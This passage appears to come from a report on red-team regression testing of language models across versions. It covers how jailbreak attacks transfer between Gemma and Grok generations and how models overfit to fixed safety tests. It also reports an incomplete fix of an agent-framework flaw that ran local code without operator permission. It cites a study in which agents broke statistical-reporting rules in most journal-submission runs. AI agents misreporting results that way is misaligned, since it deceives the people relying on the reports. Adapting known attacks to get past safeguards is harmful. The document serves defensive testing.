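Reusing exact prompts may reveal few failures after a large change to the model. When Mitra replayed attacks from one Gemma generation on another, at most 7.9% produced harmful responses. Among the attacks that succeeded on Gemma 3, any two of the three older and newer collections shared only 20% to 35% of their combinations of attack strategy, encoding and harm category. A regression set built from one version's failures would therefore miss many weaknesses that another version's failures would reveal.

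The idea behind an attack may still work after its original wording stops working. *REPRO* (2026), which presents an automated attack generator, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation. This was an informal observation with no measured success rate. It is compatible with Mitra's low figures because those came from unadapted prompts. Testers may therefore do better to store a description of each attack and have an attacker write new versions for each checkpoint.

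In the Gemma data, harm categories predicted later failures better than individual prompts did. Cybercrime had the highest attack success rate in the first three generations. Misinformation ranked second in Gemma 3 and first in Gemma 4. A tester who concentrated on each generation's two worst categories would have included the next generation's worst category every time. But that tester could have missed the sharp rise in misinformation in Gemma 3, and three transitions are too few to establish a rule.

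A model can also learn to pass the old tests. Developers often fix a failure by training on examples like it, and passing those examples is then weak evidence of how the model handles other prompts. Even without such training, developers can favour a model that happens to do well on a fixed set of tests. Suppose five release candidates each have a true failure rate of 5%, and the developer keeps the one with the fewest failures on 100 tests. That candidate's observed failure rate will average 2.6%. Zhang and colleagues mention a system for improving models and their tools that has a similar problem because it reuses the same validation tests. To limit this effect, testers can keep some tests hidden from the training team and regularly write new variants.

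Passing the original test also does not prove that the underlying weakness is gone. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, tested a repaired security flaw in PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents. The flaw could make the framework run local code without the operator's permission. In version 4.6.31, the original attack no longer worked, but a second route to the same weakness stayed open until the next version. This single case in ordinary software shows that replaying the original attack can miss an incomplete fix, but not how often that happens.

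Language models can also behave very differently in similar situations. Li and colleagues gave 12 models two scenarios in which an agent checks whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and writes a report. The models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A regression set that contained only the grant renewal scenario would lead testers to underestimate the risk in the journal submission scenario.

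Garware also guards against passes caused by a broken test. A "no violation" result counts only if a permitted action succeeds in the same run; otherwise it is inconclusive. Checkpoint testers could do the same by sending a harmless request through the same tools and having the grader mark a stored response known to be a failure. If either check goes wrong, the lack of failures is not evidence of a fix.

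### When to let old failures go

Testers can waste probes by continuing to average in C's old failures after its fix. Those failures can also lead them to unfairly reject a repaired model, for example by requiring a perfect record. Suppose testers will declare C fixed only when they are 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3%. They could run 99 probes and require no failures, but a model with a true rate of 1% would pass only 37% of the time. Allowing one failure in 157 probes gives the same confidence, and the repaired model would pass 53% of the time. With more probes, testers could allow more failures and would be less likely to reject a repaired model.

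When estimating the current rate, testers should discard old results if the rate has clearly jumped and the new checkpoint has enough probes of its own. They should also exclude results from an earlier grader if they can't regrade the responses, and results obtained with tools or filters that the system no longer uses. If a failure is severe, they should save the transcript and keep testing for that failure even after excluding the result from the estimate.

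Testers can retire regression tests more gradually. A test that fails 20% of the time has a 4% chance of passing 14 times in a row. If testers run each test once per checkpoint and retire it after 14 consecutive passes, C's tests will still be in the set when its failures return after nine quiet checkpoints. A longer quiet period could lead testers to retire them before the failures return, so testers should archive retired tests and restore them if fresh probes find new failures in the category.
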